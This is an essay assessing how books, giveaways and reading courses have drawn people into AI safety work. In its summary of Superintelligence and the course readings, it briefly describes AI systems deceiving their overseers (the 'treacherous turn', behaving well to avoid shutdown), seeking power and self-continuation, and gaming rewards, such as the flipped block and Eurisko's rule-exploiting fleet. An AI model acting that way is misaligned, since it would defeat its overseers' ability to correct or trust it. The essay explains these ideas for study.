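The published results don't report what share of the people who came through HPMOR joined the alignment community, or what share of those who came through a search engine did. If the HPMOR share were higher, this would suggest that the novel either influenced its readers or attracted people who were already inclined to care about AI. If it weren't, the novel's main contribution would be the number of people it brought to the forum. Screwtape releases responses from people who consent to it, so anyone could compare the two groups.

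## What did Superintelligence add?

Regular readers of LessWrong would have found few new ideas in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both been writing about dangerous AI for more than a decade, and both had belonged to an online discussion group for Extropians, people who hoped technology would end disease and even death. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) credited him less with originality than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas".

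The Oxford name made those ideas respectable. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics avoided it for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A professor could cite a book from Oxford University Press without that fear, and academic journals could review it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), for example, reviewed it in *Futures*.

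The book also set out the whole case in order and in one place, which the Sequences never did. Bostrom had been writing about threats to human survival in general, but his chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into its own file.

### The argument

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field that matters. His argument that it could destroy humanity has five main premises.

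1. Humanity could reach superintelligence by several routes. Programmers might build it, scientists might copy a human brain into software, or people might enhance their own brains, so a dead end on one route wouldn't rule it out.
2. The takeoff, meaning the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be fast. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes days or less, and slow if it takes decades or longer.
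3. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine much cleverer than any mathematician might care about nothing except proving one theorem.
4. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for the now familiar point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. The machine with the theorem might turn the whole Earth into computers to help with the proof.
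5. The control problem is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what people want. Bostrom worries that this will take longer to solve than building the machine.

The earlier example of the hospital waiting list covered goals, interference and control. Bostrom says much more about speed. He expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows as a fraction:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

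*O* is optimisation power, the skilled effort going into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the work, *O* depends on how many of them there are. Once the system does most of the work itself, *O* rises with *I*, and if *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Whether takeoff is fast therefore depends on whether improvements get harder to find as quickly as the system gets better at finding them, which the formula doesn't specify.

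Speed matters because people can correct a slowly improving system as its faults appear. In a fast takeoff they might get only one attempt, and the first project to succeed might gain a large enough lead to dominate the world. Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system behaves well to avoid being switched off, and stops behaving well once nobody can switch it off. If he is right, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

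The orthogonality thesis allows a brilliant machine to have a terrible goal, but doesn't make one likely. To argue that it's likely, Bostrom also has to claim that people will probably fail to specify a good goal, and he gives some real examples of how this happens. In 1981 a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game and won a national tournament with thousands of small ships that couldn't move, most of them there to absorb enemy fire. Its opponents demanded a change in the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

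Bostrom was less certain of what he wrote in *Superintelligence* than his reputation suggests. He said that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

### Praise from outside the field

The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That ranking is probably why it is called a *Times* bestseller by Khatchadourian and on Nick Bostrom's website. Sales figures are hard to find. The bookseller BookPine advertises more than 130,000 copies sold but gives no source, so the number may be wrong.

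Newspaper reviewers mostly found the prose difficult but the subject worth the effort. The *Financial Times* called the language opaque but accepted that society should start thinking about how to give future machines good values. The *Guardian* pointed out that even the best machines of the day were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that people had been predicting their triumph since the 1960s. Its reviewer still thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility.

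The endorsements that made headlines came from technology executives. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he would highly recommend it. Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a start-up investor, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

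AI researchers' attitudes changed too, but more slowly. Some years before the book, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had gathered some of them at Asilomar in California to consider the long-term dangers. Most were sceptical, and one organiser summed up the mood as interesting but academic. In January 2015 researchers met Bostrom and others in Puerto Rico, and many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial".

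AI itself had improved a great deal between the meetings, so the book may not deserve the credit for this change. In late 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before machines could describe the contents of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions. Researchers who saw this had a reason to reconsider even if they hadn't read Bostrom.

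### Objections and replies

Most of the researchers who dismissed Bostrom thought he was worrying far too early. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, granted that the field would one day face profound philosophical questions, but said nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

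Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can be too pessimistic about timing, as Rutherford was, but they can also be too optimistic. The scientists who proposed the first AI project in 1955 expected significant progress on language and abstract thought in one summer. Still, Etzioni's forecast now looks worse than Bostrom's caution, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

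Other critics questioned the takeoff. The Asilomar group doubted that software could rewrite itself without breaking, or become more intelligent without slowly learning from experience. David McAllester, who led its discussion of the long term, answered that he would be uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years. He did not rebut these doubts, but someone who shares them can still want a few people to work on the problem.

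Bostrom argued that machine intelligence could jump suddenly. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so a machine that had laboriously reached the first level might need only a small step to reach the second. Katja Grace examined this argument in Grace (2015), a series of posts for the research project AI Impacts. She called it superficially plausible but concluded that brain size was not a good reason to expect a short gap, since a small difference in design can still be very hard to find.

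Jaron Lanier, a technology writer at Microsoft, thought the whole debate was about religion, and that believers were using an end-of-the-world story to cope with being human. Bostrom has paid a company to freeze his body after death in the hope of revival, which gives this view some support. But Lanier's point is about motives, and Bostrom could be right about machines even if he longs for immortality.

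In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), Bostrom complained that people formed opinions on the subject too quickly and that many senior intellectuals didn't know the recent work. This is close to telling critics to read the Sequences, although he could at least point them to a single book. He did better at the Royal Society that year, when an audience member argued that nobody would be able to contain advanced AI. Bostrom answered that some people think control is hopeless and others think it will take care of itself, and both groups conclude that they needn't do anything now.

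### A reading group on LessWrong

MIRI encouraged people to read the book together. In *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), Grace invited LessWrong users to discuss about half a chapter a week, starting on 15 September. She was an interesting choice because a commenter had listed her in 2011 among the well-informed readers who disagreed with MIRI. Each week she posted a summary with notes and questions, and readers discussed them in the comments. People who had no time for the book could join in by reading only her summaries.

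She divided the book into 29 weekly topics, so without a break the group would have finished on 30 March 2015. The book takes about eight hours to read, which works out to roughly 17 minutes of reading a week.

The discussion started well. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, both commented on Grace's first weekly post. LessWrong lists 233 comments on that post, 139 in the third week and 114 in the fifth. By late November a weekly post drew 50. Many people had probably dropped out, though comments are a poor measure of reading, because some people comment many times and others read without commenting. Nobody on a public forum would notice that someone had stopped coming, but the later reading courses put people in small groups with a facilitator who could notice.

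Superintelligence opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper, and put off the question of how to tame it. One participant in the reading group showed the fable to several acquaintances, who also knew the book's title. Most of them thought it was about the futility of bending nature to human wishes. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is a good example of inferential distance.

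### The readers who built AI companies

In December 2015 Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, with themselves as co-chairs. *Timeline of AI safety* counts its founding as a sign that AI safety was going mainstream, but OpenAI also set out to build advanced AI. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman's reason, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*, was that he wanted AI to be available to everyone and "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

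Giving everyone access to superintelligence addresses Bostrom's worry that one project could dominate the world, but it doesn't solve the control problem, and it makes things worse if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Scott Alexander made a similar point on Slate Star Codex with a fable that ends with both hemispheres in ruins within a week.

Altman later gave Yudkowsky part of the credit. In a tweet of 3 February 2023, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he said Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky probably did not welcome this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a press article reposted on a blog,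 reports that Yudkowsky cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation, and suggests that Altman may have been trolling him.

On one reading of this history, the texts spread concern, and the founders built AI companies because they wanted someone careful to do it. Altman's 2015 posts support this. In the second part, which a LessWrong user reposted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he asks governments to regulate superhuman AI, monitor the companies developing it and fund safety research. Musk pledged $10 million for safety research in the same year. Other people were going to build AI anyway. Google had already bought DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who worked for Google, told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton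 said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

The other reading is that the texts spread interest in the technology. A writer who argues that a machine could take over the world also tells ambitious people how valuable it would be. If the first such machine will decide humanity's future, readers who trust themselves more than their rivals have a reason to build it first. Altman wrote that ideal regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", and few founders think they are the bad guys. Bostrom told the Royal Society audience that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full potential, and he did not tell his readers to stay away from AI.

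Both readings can be true of the same person, but they differ over what would have happened without the texts. Altman's tweet is weak evidence on that question, because he was needling a critic and describing decisions more than seven years old. He had been a student in Stanford's AI lab, so his interest in AI didn't begin with Yudkowsky or Bostrom. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before *Superintelligence* came out. The texts probably had more influence on who started OpenAI, and how they justified it, than on whether anyone would try to build AGI.

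This makes recruitment an unreliable measure of what a text achieved. Someone who reads a book and founds a large AI company may affect the risk more, for better or worse, than a hundred readers who become safety researchers. The circle of people involved was also small. Altman thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading drafts of his posts. Amodei later worked at OpenAI, and left to co-found its rival Anthropic in 2021.

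### How the book has aged

Bostrom wrote before large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text and now power chatbots such as ChatGPT. He discussed at length copying brains into software and enhancing human brains, neither of which has come close to producing superintelligence. He also expected machines to be rigidly fixed on their final goals, but a chatbot that writes a poem for one person and a tax letter for the next doesn't obviously have a final goal.

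Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from human writing, which has made it easier to get a machine to understand what its makers mean. Bostrom had already distinguished understanding what they mean from caring about it, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. His account of takeoff is harder to judge. OpenAI released a series of steadily better models over several years, quite unlike a sudden leap from village idiot to genius. But people did most of the work of improving those models, and Bostrom expected the intelligence explosion to come when machines took over that work.

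Others have suggested different books for newcomers. Three of the eleven people interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an EA Forum post, named *Superintelligence* as an important influence on their decision to work on AI safety, but the post says it may no longer be the best book to recommend. It suggests Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, and the only reason it gives is that they are more recent. Russell's book would suit a reader who wants an argument similar to Bostrom's, since Russell thinks it is a mistake to build machines that pursue fixed goals. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which starts from the way companies train neural networks today. The book is now so prominent that even the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)* page lists a post about it first.

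Bostrom still stands by his book, which his website calls "prescient", but he has moved on to a happier question. In 2015 he told Khatchadourian that it was more useful to describe the pitfalls than to work out how to furnish "the great palace a thousand years from now". But in *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asks what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well. On Apple Books, the publisher describes a world of material abundance in which nobody has to work.

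## Did giving the books to gifted students work?

Most readers of HPMOR and *Superintelligence* found the books themselves or heard about them from friends. Two separate projects in Russia instead offered printed copies of HPMOR to students who had done well in academic olympiads, the mathematics and science contests for the best school pupils. Many of the students seem to have loved the novel, but there is almost no evidence about whether it led any of them into AI safety.

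### The case for a $28,000 grant

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives donors' money to projects meant to improve the distant future. He asked for $28,000 to give HPMOR to students at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv that year and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg in 2020. The organisers had agreed to hand out the books as prizes. About 650 students would each receive a copy, at about $43 a copy for a novel of some 2,000 printed pages.

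Oliver Habryka, a Long-Term Future Fund manager who also worked on LessWrong, argued for the grant in the fund's *April 2019* report (2019). He considered how the novel affects its readers, whether olympiad students were the right audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

His evidence about readers came from people he knew. He wrote that a substantial number of the top people in his community had come in through HPMOR, including some of the fund's managers and some grant recipients from the same round. He also thought the novel taught scientific thinking unusually well. Real scientific findings limit what can happen in the story, and a careful reader can work out the plot before the end. He thought this teaches people to treat the world as something they can understand.

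But successful readers are a poor guide to a book's effect on readers in general, because a fund manager meets them at work and hardly ever meets the others. Habryka put HPMOR's readership at hundreds of thousands or more. Suppose 300,000 people have read it and 300 of them now work on AI safety. Then one reader in a thousand has entered the field, and some of those 300 would have done so anyway.

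Habryka had better grounds for choosing olympiad students. He argued that the contests select strongly for intelligence, and that the students were young enough to change their plans because most hadn't yet chosen a university. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) found that medallists from the international science olympiads make up 5% of the winners of major science prizes, and 13% in mathematics. The medallists were ten times as likely to win a major prize as undergraduates from the world's top ten universities. However, Yagudin's books were for everyone who took part, and only about half of IMO contestants win a medal. Students with a talent for science also won't necessarily care about AI risk.

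Habryka called the team the weakest part of his argument. He didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, a programme for mathematically gifted school students, and with the people who had already printed HPMOR in Russian. But in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Mikhail Samin (2025) denied that his team, which had printed that edition, was involved. Samin had been surprised to learn of the grant.

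### The objections

Habryka also posted his reasoning on the EA Forum, where one critic objected. The critic wrote that effective altruists promise donors evidence and careful analysis, and that the fund had offered neither for the claim that this was among the best uses of $28,000. The critic suggested cheaper books about effective altruism, or a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, if the aim was to recruit students to the movement, and argued that olympiad winners needed lessons in reasoning less than almost anyone. The critic also expected newcomers who saw the grant to lose faith in the whole movement.

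Habryka answered that he wanted to help the students think clearly about the long-term future and meet others interested in it, not to recruit them. He said it would be wrong to talk teenagers into joining a movement. He had taken part in SPARC events and was confident olympiad winners lacked some of the skills HPMOR teaches. Some of the organisers had read the novel and liked it, so they were glad to give it as a prize. Yagudin doubted they would have accepted the other books. The alternative was probably to give the students nothing.

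This is a good answer to the complaint about cheaper books, but it doesn't show that $28,000 would do more good here than in some other project, which was the critic's main point. The reply about recruitment also weakens Habryka's case. His strongest evidence was that HPMOR had brought talented people into the community, and he was now saying this mattered less than whether the book made students think better. Better thinking is much harder to measure, and the rough check on LessWrong users found no sign that people who had read the Sequences were better forecasters.

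Yagudin added that he hadn't approached the organisers as an effective altruist, to avoid risking the movement's reputation, but he planned to include a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality with the prize. Habryka relied on the olympiads to protect the students, many of whom were minors, but the organisers could only protect them properly if they knew who was behind the gift and why.

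Others in the discussion wondered whether to give each student only the first volume and spend the rest of the money on an audio version. Habryka thought a full set would look like a serious prize, and that few students would send off for the later volumes. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the novel if he had sent a link instead. HPMOR is free online, so the case for printing it depends on people being more likely to read a printed copy than a link, and the evidence for that is Habryka's guess about the people who borrowed his.

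### Who paid

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers first announced recommendations worth $923,150, but the fund later reported paying out $875,150. The $48,000 difference is Yagudin's $28,000 plus $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the payments, was still considering Yagudin's grant when a private donor decided to fund it instead. The fund therefore recommended the grant for the books but never paid it, so it is inaccurate to list the books among the fund's grants.

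It is unclear how many students received a copy. The pandemic forced the 2020 IMO online, so the students never gathered in St Petersburg, and Samin thought most of the money should have been returned. He also doubted that Yagudin's team could contact the students it did reach. Nobody seems to have published what those students did afterwards.

The damage to the movement's reputation is slightly easier to see. A forum that makes fun of rationalists gleefully quoted Habryka's write-up. In 2025, six years after the grant, a commenter on the EA Forum mistook Samin's project for it and scolded him for wasting the money.

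### The Russian edition

Samin had paid for his books with a crowdfunding campaign. The team's announcement, reposted as prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, says the campaign raised 11 million roubles. The team printed 21,000 copies, each in three hardback volumes, and sent 11,000 of them to the campaign's backers. The budget comes to a little over 500 roubles a copy, or less than $10.

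In December 2022 Samin began posting the remaining copies to winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computing and the sciences. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he asked for ideas on how to use the books and reasoned that talented people would read the novel, pass it on to friends and absorb some of its values. The team would then email them about effective altruism and careers that do a lot of good, and he expected some to get involved and find a problem to work on. As anecdotal evidence, he said that most Russian effective altruists had found the movement by reading HPMOR and then the Sequences.

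He had planned to translate a career guide first and send it out with HPMOR. But Russia had just restricted mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and he wasn't sure the novel would stay legal, so he hurried to give the copies away.

By August 2024 he had sent 1,400 copies to olympiad winners, along with hundreds of copies of two nonfiction books, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, to those who wanted them. By January 2025 the team had contact details for about 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and its counterpart in computing. It had also sent 2,126 copies to public libraries. Delivery cost about $5 a copy on average, according to Samin, though posting one abroad could cost $40 to $100. The team can't sell the books for copyright reasons, so postage is nearly the whole cost of giving another one away.

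But the team's only follow-up had been to email some recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for gifted teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. Samin had no time to do more, and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. He wanted a researcher to go through the list of medallists, send the most promising ones a short explanation of AI risk and offer them a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of most researchers' time than the technical work they would otherwise do.

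On LessWrong, a reader of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* said the plan strongly resembled a "cult tactic". Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about an important problem and be able to work on it if they decided they should. His plan to send a plain explanation of AI risk seems more open than sending a novel whose premise has nothing to do with AI.

Two former IMO medallists also disagreed about the project on the EA Forum. One had come to AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and found the plan extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in sending the novel to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were such a useful audience.

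### What the recipients thought of it

On 1 May 2026 the team posted *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* on LessWrong. More than half of the people who rated the books gave them ten out of ten. The post doesn't include how many people that was, or what share of recipients answered. Its author had asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to turn the team's statistics into a web page, and warned that the page might contain some mistakes outside the data.

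The number of recipients who thought the novel was perfect depends on the response rate. If all 1,500 recipients on the team's 2025 list answered, it was more than 750, but if only one in five did, it could be as low as 150, and those who didn't answer may never have opened the book. People who enjoyed a 2,000-page novel are also more likely to answer questions about it.

The recipients were also not a random group of olympiad winners, because every one of them had asked for the book. Some had already read it online, often because of the team's earlier publicity. Reading it again can't have introduced those students to anything new, though they were probably very pleased to own it.

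Even a perfect rating from every recipient would only show that they liked the book. To learn whether it influenced their careers, the team would have to ask what they had heard about AI risk before reading it, what they read next and what they do now. Nothing in the post suggests that the team has done this. The team was still asking for ideas about what to do with the readers on its list, and it had 5,500 copies left, only about 500 fewer than in January 2025. The crowdfunded money had run out, and the team was paying for delivery itself.

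### What a recruit might cost

The ratings can't tell us how much it costs to bring someone into AI safety this way, but a rough calculation shows what we would need to know. The cost of one additional recruit is

*c* / (*r* × *n* × *j*)

where *c* is the cost of a copy, *r* is the share of recipients who read it, *n* is the share of those readers who would not otherwise have met the idea of AI risk, and *j* is the share of that last group who end up working on AI safety.

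Only *c* is known. Suppose that 30% of recipients read the novel, 30% of those readers would not have encountered AI risk without it, and 1% of that group go into the field. Of the 650 students in Yagudin's plan, 195 would read the novel, about 59 of them would not otherwise have encountered AI risk, and an average of about 0.6 would go into the field. The cost would be about $48,000 per recruit. For Samin's copies, which are already printed and cost $5 each to deliver, it would be about $5,600.

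The table changes one of these guesses at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Guess that changes | Range | Cost per recruit at $43 a copy | Cost per recruit at $5 a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $48,000 | $5,600 |
| Share who read it | 15% to 60% | $96,000 to $24,000 | $11,000 to $2,800 |
| Share who would not otherwise have met AI risk | 10% to 50% | $144,000 to $29,000 | $17,000 to $3,300 |
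| Share of those who join the field | 0.1% to 5% | $479,000 to $9,600 | $56,000 to $1,100 |

The share who join the field matters most, because it changes the answer by a factor of fifty, while each of the other two guesses changes it by a factor of four or five. Nobody has measured that share for either project. For comparison, in the same round the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, whose own route into the field began with HPMOR, to spend more time on his research. If the books cost $48,000 for each person who joined, they would look like a reasonable way to find another Turner, but at $479,000 the fund could have paid for sixteen grants the size of Turner's to people already doing the work.

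The share of recipients who would not otherwise have heard of AI risk has probably fallen since 2019. Samin posted his first copies to olympiad winners within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Mathematicians are also likely to come across the subject at work. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, a study of the medallists' careers, ranks OpenAI among their top four employers.

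That ranking suggests that some readers may go on to make AI more capable, a harm the formula leaves out. The formula also leaves out some benefits. A reader who would have heard of AI risk anyway may take it seriously only because of the novel. Samin also hopes that Russian machine learning researchers who know the book will be easier to talk out of building something dangerous.

The team has the recipients' email addresses, so it could find out fairly cheaply how many read the book and how many had already heard of AI risk. But a follow-up survey couldn't settle the largest unknown, which is how many additional recruits the books produced. On the middle guesses, 1,500 copies produce between one and two. Even if the team had given the novel to 1,500 olympiad winners and withheld it from 1,500 others, the expected difference between the groups would be one or two people, which could easily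 be due to chance.

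## How do reading courses work, and what have they achieved?

People who run reading courses know much more about their readers than people who give away novels. They keep application forms, and in recent years they have also recorded who attended and who finished a project. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, a post from June 2024, counts 123 people from one round who were by then working on AI safety. But 103 of them were already doing so, or hoping to, when they applied. BlueDot didn't compare them with similar people who hadn't taken the course.

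### One week of the course

Participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course Richard Ngo designed, were expected to spend about two hours a week preparing, mostly by reading. They then met for an hour and a half, usually by video call, in groups of four to six with a facilitator. The organisers grouped people with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, so that an engineer wouldn't have to spend time on explanations of neural networks.

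The second week of Ngo's late 2022 version, "Goals and misalignment", covers how a trained system could end up pursuing the wrong goal. He estimates that its four core readings take 90 minutes.

The first reading, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, collects cases of systems that earned a high score without doing what their designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block. The arm flipped the block over instead. The second reading, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end anyway. The third is a chapter of *Superintelligence* on why almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power. In the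 last, Ngo considers how all these problems might arise in systems trained with deep learning.

Participants also choose an exercise. In one, they say why the explanation for the coin doesn't fit cases like the blocks. With the blocks, the arm did exactly what its designers had rewarded, so the fault lay in the reward. In the coin game, the designers had rewarded the right thing, but running to the end of the level had always led to the coin in training, and the agent learned to do that instead. Researchers call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment. Someone who confuses the two may think that a better reward would solve both.

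Ngo supplies discussion prompts for the meeting that need no preparation. One is about when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning, and how its "goal" differs from a person's. The others are about how far humans have departed from what evolution selected them for, and how anyone could tell, and whether a machine that cared only about the next few minutes would still want power. The chess question might have helped the participant who had assumed that any superintelligence would single-mindedly pursue a goal, because discussing it can lead people to consider what having a goal involves.

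After the last week of reading, participants have four weeks to spend at least ten hours on a project. They might train a small neural network, summarise a reading they found difficult or look for an undiscovered quirk in a language model. They then present the result to their group. Ngo wanted participants to go beyond discussing other people's ideas and take a first step towards contributing their own.

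### What a course adds to a book

Many participants valued the deadline. One participant in the summer 2021 round said the course had covered things they had been planning for several years to read. They would probably have read most of it eventually, but the course brought the most valuable readings forward by months or years. Participants spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, more than the 3.5 hours the timetable required. LessWrong's reading group on *Superintelligence* asked for far less reading, but its discussions still dwindled.

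The group also makes the subject seem less strange. Several participants said that AI risk felt more like a real concern once they had met people who took it seriously. Meeting such people is a good way to keep a newcomer from dismissing an argument because it sounds like science fiction. But it doesn't show that the argument is sound, and people who all applied to study AI risk may be slow to notice the argument's weak points.

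How well a course corrects misreadings depends on its facilitators, and good ones were scarce. The organisers roughly graded the 28 facilitators of summer 2021 by their knowledge of machine learning. Eleven were at the level of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a doctorate in machine learning or worked in it professionally. All had read about AI safety before, some much more than others. At the end of the course, participants often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, which the second week was supposed to explain.

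Later organisers relied less on the facilitator. In an activity called teach-swap-explain, each participant researches a topic and explains it to another participant, and then everyone discusses it. Participants consistently named this among their favourite activities, according to BlueDot Impact's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. The activity works badly if someone hasn't done the exercise, which gives people a reason to do it.

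Readers of a book also have to work out for themselves what to do next. The course introduced participants to researchers and to each other, and some found collaborators or heard about jobs. BlueDot Impact now emphasizes this help more than the reading. In its April 2026 post *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, it notes that anyone can read the course materials free online. The reasons it gives for applying are a community of more than 8,000 people, one-to-one advice, and grants, including some for people changing careers.

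### From a reading group in Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

The course began as a way to fix problems with a reading group. Newcomers to the AI safety group in Cambridge came to discuss a technical paper, couldn't follow it and didn't come back, and the experienced members had to keep explaining the same ideas. In November 2020 Ngo discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan, who went on to run the course, and offered to put together an introduction.

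An earlier project called RAISE tried to teach AI safety with its own materials and failed. In a comment on *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, someone who had worked on RAISE said the new course had succeeded because it used existing readings. The commenter was "honestly perplexed" that nobody at RAISE had thought of that.

In the trial in early 2021, ten leaders of local AI safety groups took the course so they could later teach it. Erwan expected about 50 people to apply for the summer round, but about 260 did. Many countries were in lockdown, which may have made an online discussion group more attractive. The table shows what the organisers reported about each round.

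| Round | Applications | Places | Attendance | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | By invitation | 10 | Not reported | None reported |
| Summer 2021 | About 260 | 168 | 71% went to at least three quarters of the discussions | Not reported |
| 2022 | 450 | 342 | Not tracked | Not reported |
| February 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 17% |
| March 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | 71% at session 8 | 36% |
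| June 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | 67% at session 8 | 50% |

The attendance figures measure different things, so they can't show whether people became more or less likely to stay. They are all high for an online course, since only about 20% of people finish a typical open one. Some of that difference is probably due to who enrolled, because these participants had written an application and been accepted, whereas anyone can join an open course with a click.

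The rise in projects is more impressive, and fewer people dropped out during the project phase in June than in March. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) isn't certain why, but thinks that keeping people in the same group, giving them templates and asking them to set weekly goals might have helped. The judges rated 56% of the June projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality one, up from 15% in March. Jones blames the slight fall in attendance on an extra session, which made the course a week longer.

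Other groups could copy the course because Ngo had published his curriculum. The curriculum came first in the Centre for Effective Altruism's (2023) guide for local groups, which also linked to a version that fits all the reading into a two-hour weekly session. *AI Governance Course*, a companion programme for people interested in policy, had a similar format, with eight weeks of readings and a four-week project.

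Some programmes run by other organisers lost far more people. In winter 2023 AI Safety Collab, which offered courses in alignment and governance, had 118 applicants, and 55 never came to a session. Attendance fell from about 90% in the first week to about 40% in the eighth, and fewer than five people submitted a project. One university programme put 130 people into 13 weekly reading groups and had a high dropout rate. A commenter wondered whether the group size had contributed. Copying a short curriculum is easy, but organisers also have to find good facilitators and merge groups that shrink.

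### The courses in 2026

BlueDot is now much larger than the student group that started it. The whole 2022 round cost about £150,000, or £440 for each of 342 students. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $5 million over two years (*BlueDot Impact general support 2024*, 2024). Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a 2025 grant of $25,649,888 over three years.

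In one description of itself, BlueDot Impact says it has trained over 5,000 people, which is half its usual figure and probably out of date. Its courses are free, and according to its *AGI Strategy*, people who finish receive a certificate they can show to employers.

The alignment course had grown to 12 weeks in AI Safety Fundamentals' version, the *AI Alignment Course*, which was still online in May 2025. BlueDot's current courses take 25 to 40 hours, either part-time or in one intensive week. They mostly keep the long readings. The recommended first course, AGI Strategy, has 10 to 15 hours of reading, about as much as Ngo's original list, but people finish it in less time.

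MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group at the university that assigns no work outside its meetings. BlueDot Impact has also begun trying shorter formats. In September 2026 it published an account of Context Week, a four-day experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

BlueDot has also become more selective. It rejects more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and looks for people who are "already taking action", such as by applying for jobs or by building or writing something. It tells applicants to ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months. Selecting such people probably improves the discussions, but it also makes the course's results harder to interpret, because they were likely to do something about AI anyway.

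### What participants thought of it

Of the 168 people who took the summer 2021 course, 83 filled in the feedback form. Among them, 42% became more concerned about AI risk, 49% didn't change their minds and 5% became less concerned. Some of those who became more concerned were struck by how few people were working on the problem. Those who became less concerned felt they understood the subject better and noticed how much researchers disagreed.

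The respondents also thought they were 10% more likely, on average, to pursue a career in AI safety. The organisers asked them after the course how likely they had been before it and how likely they were now. They didn't use people's applications for the comparison, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate. But someone who enjoyed the course may remember having been less keen beforehand than they were. The people who dropped out were probably also less likely to answer.

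Most respondents thought the course was two to ten times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. One had spent five years considering work on AI safety and decided, thanks to the course, that it wasn't for them. That may have saved them several more years of wondering, though it would lower any count of graduates who joined the field.

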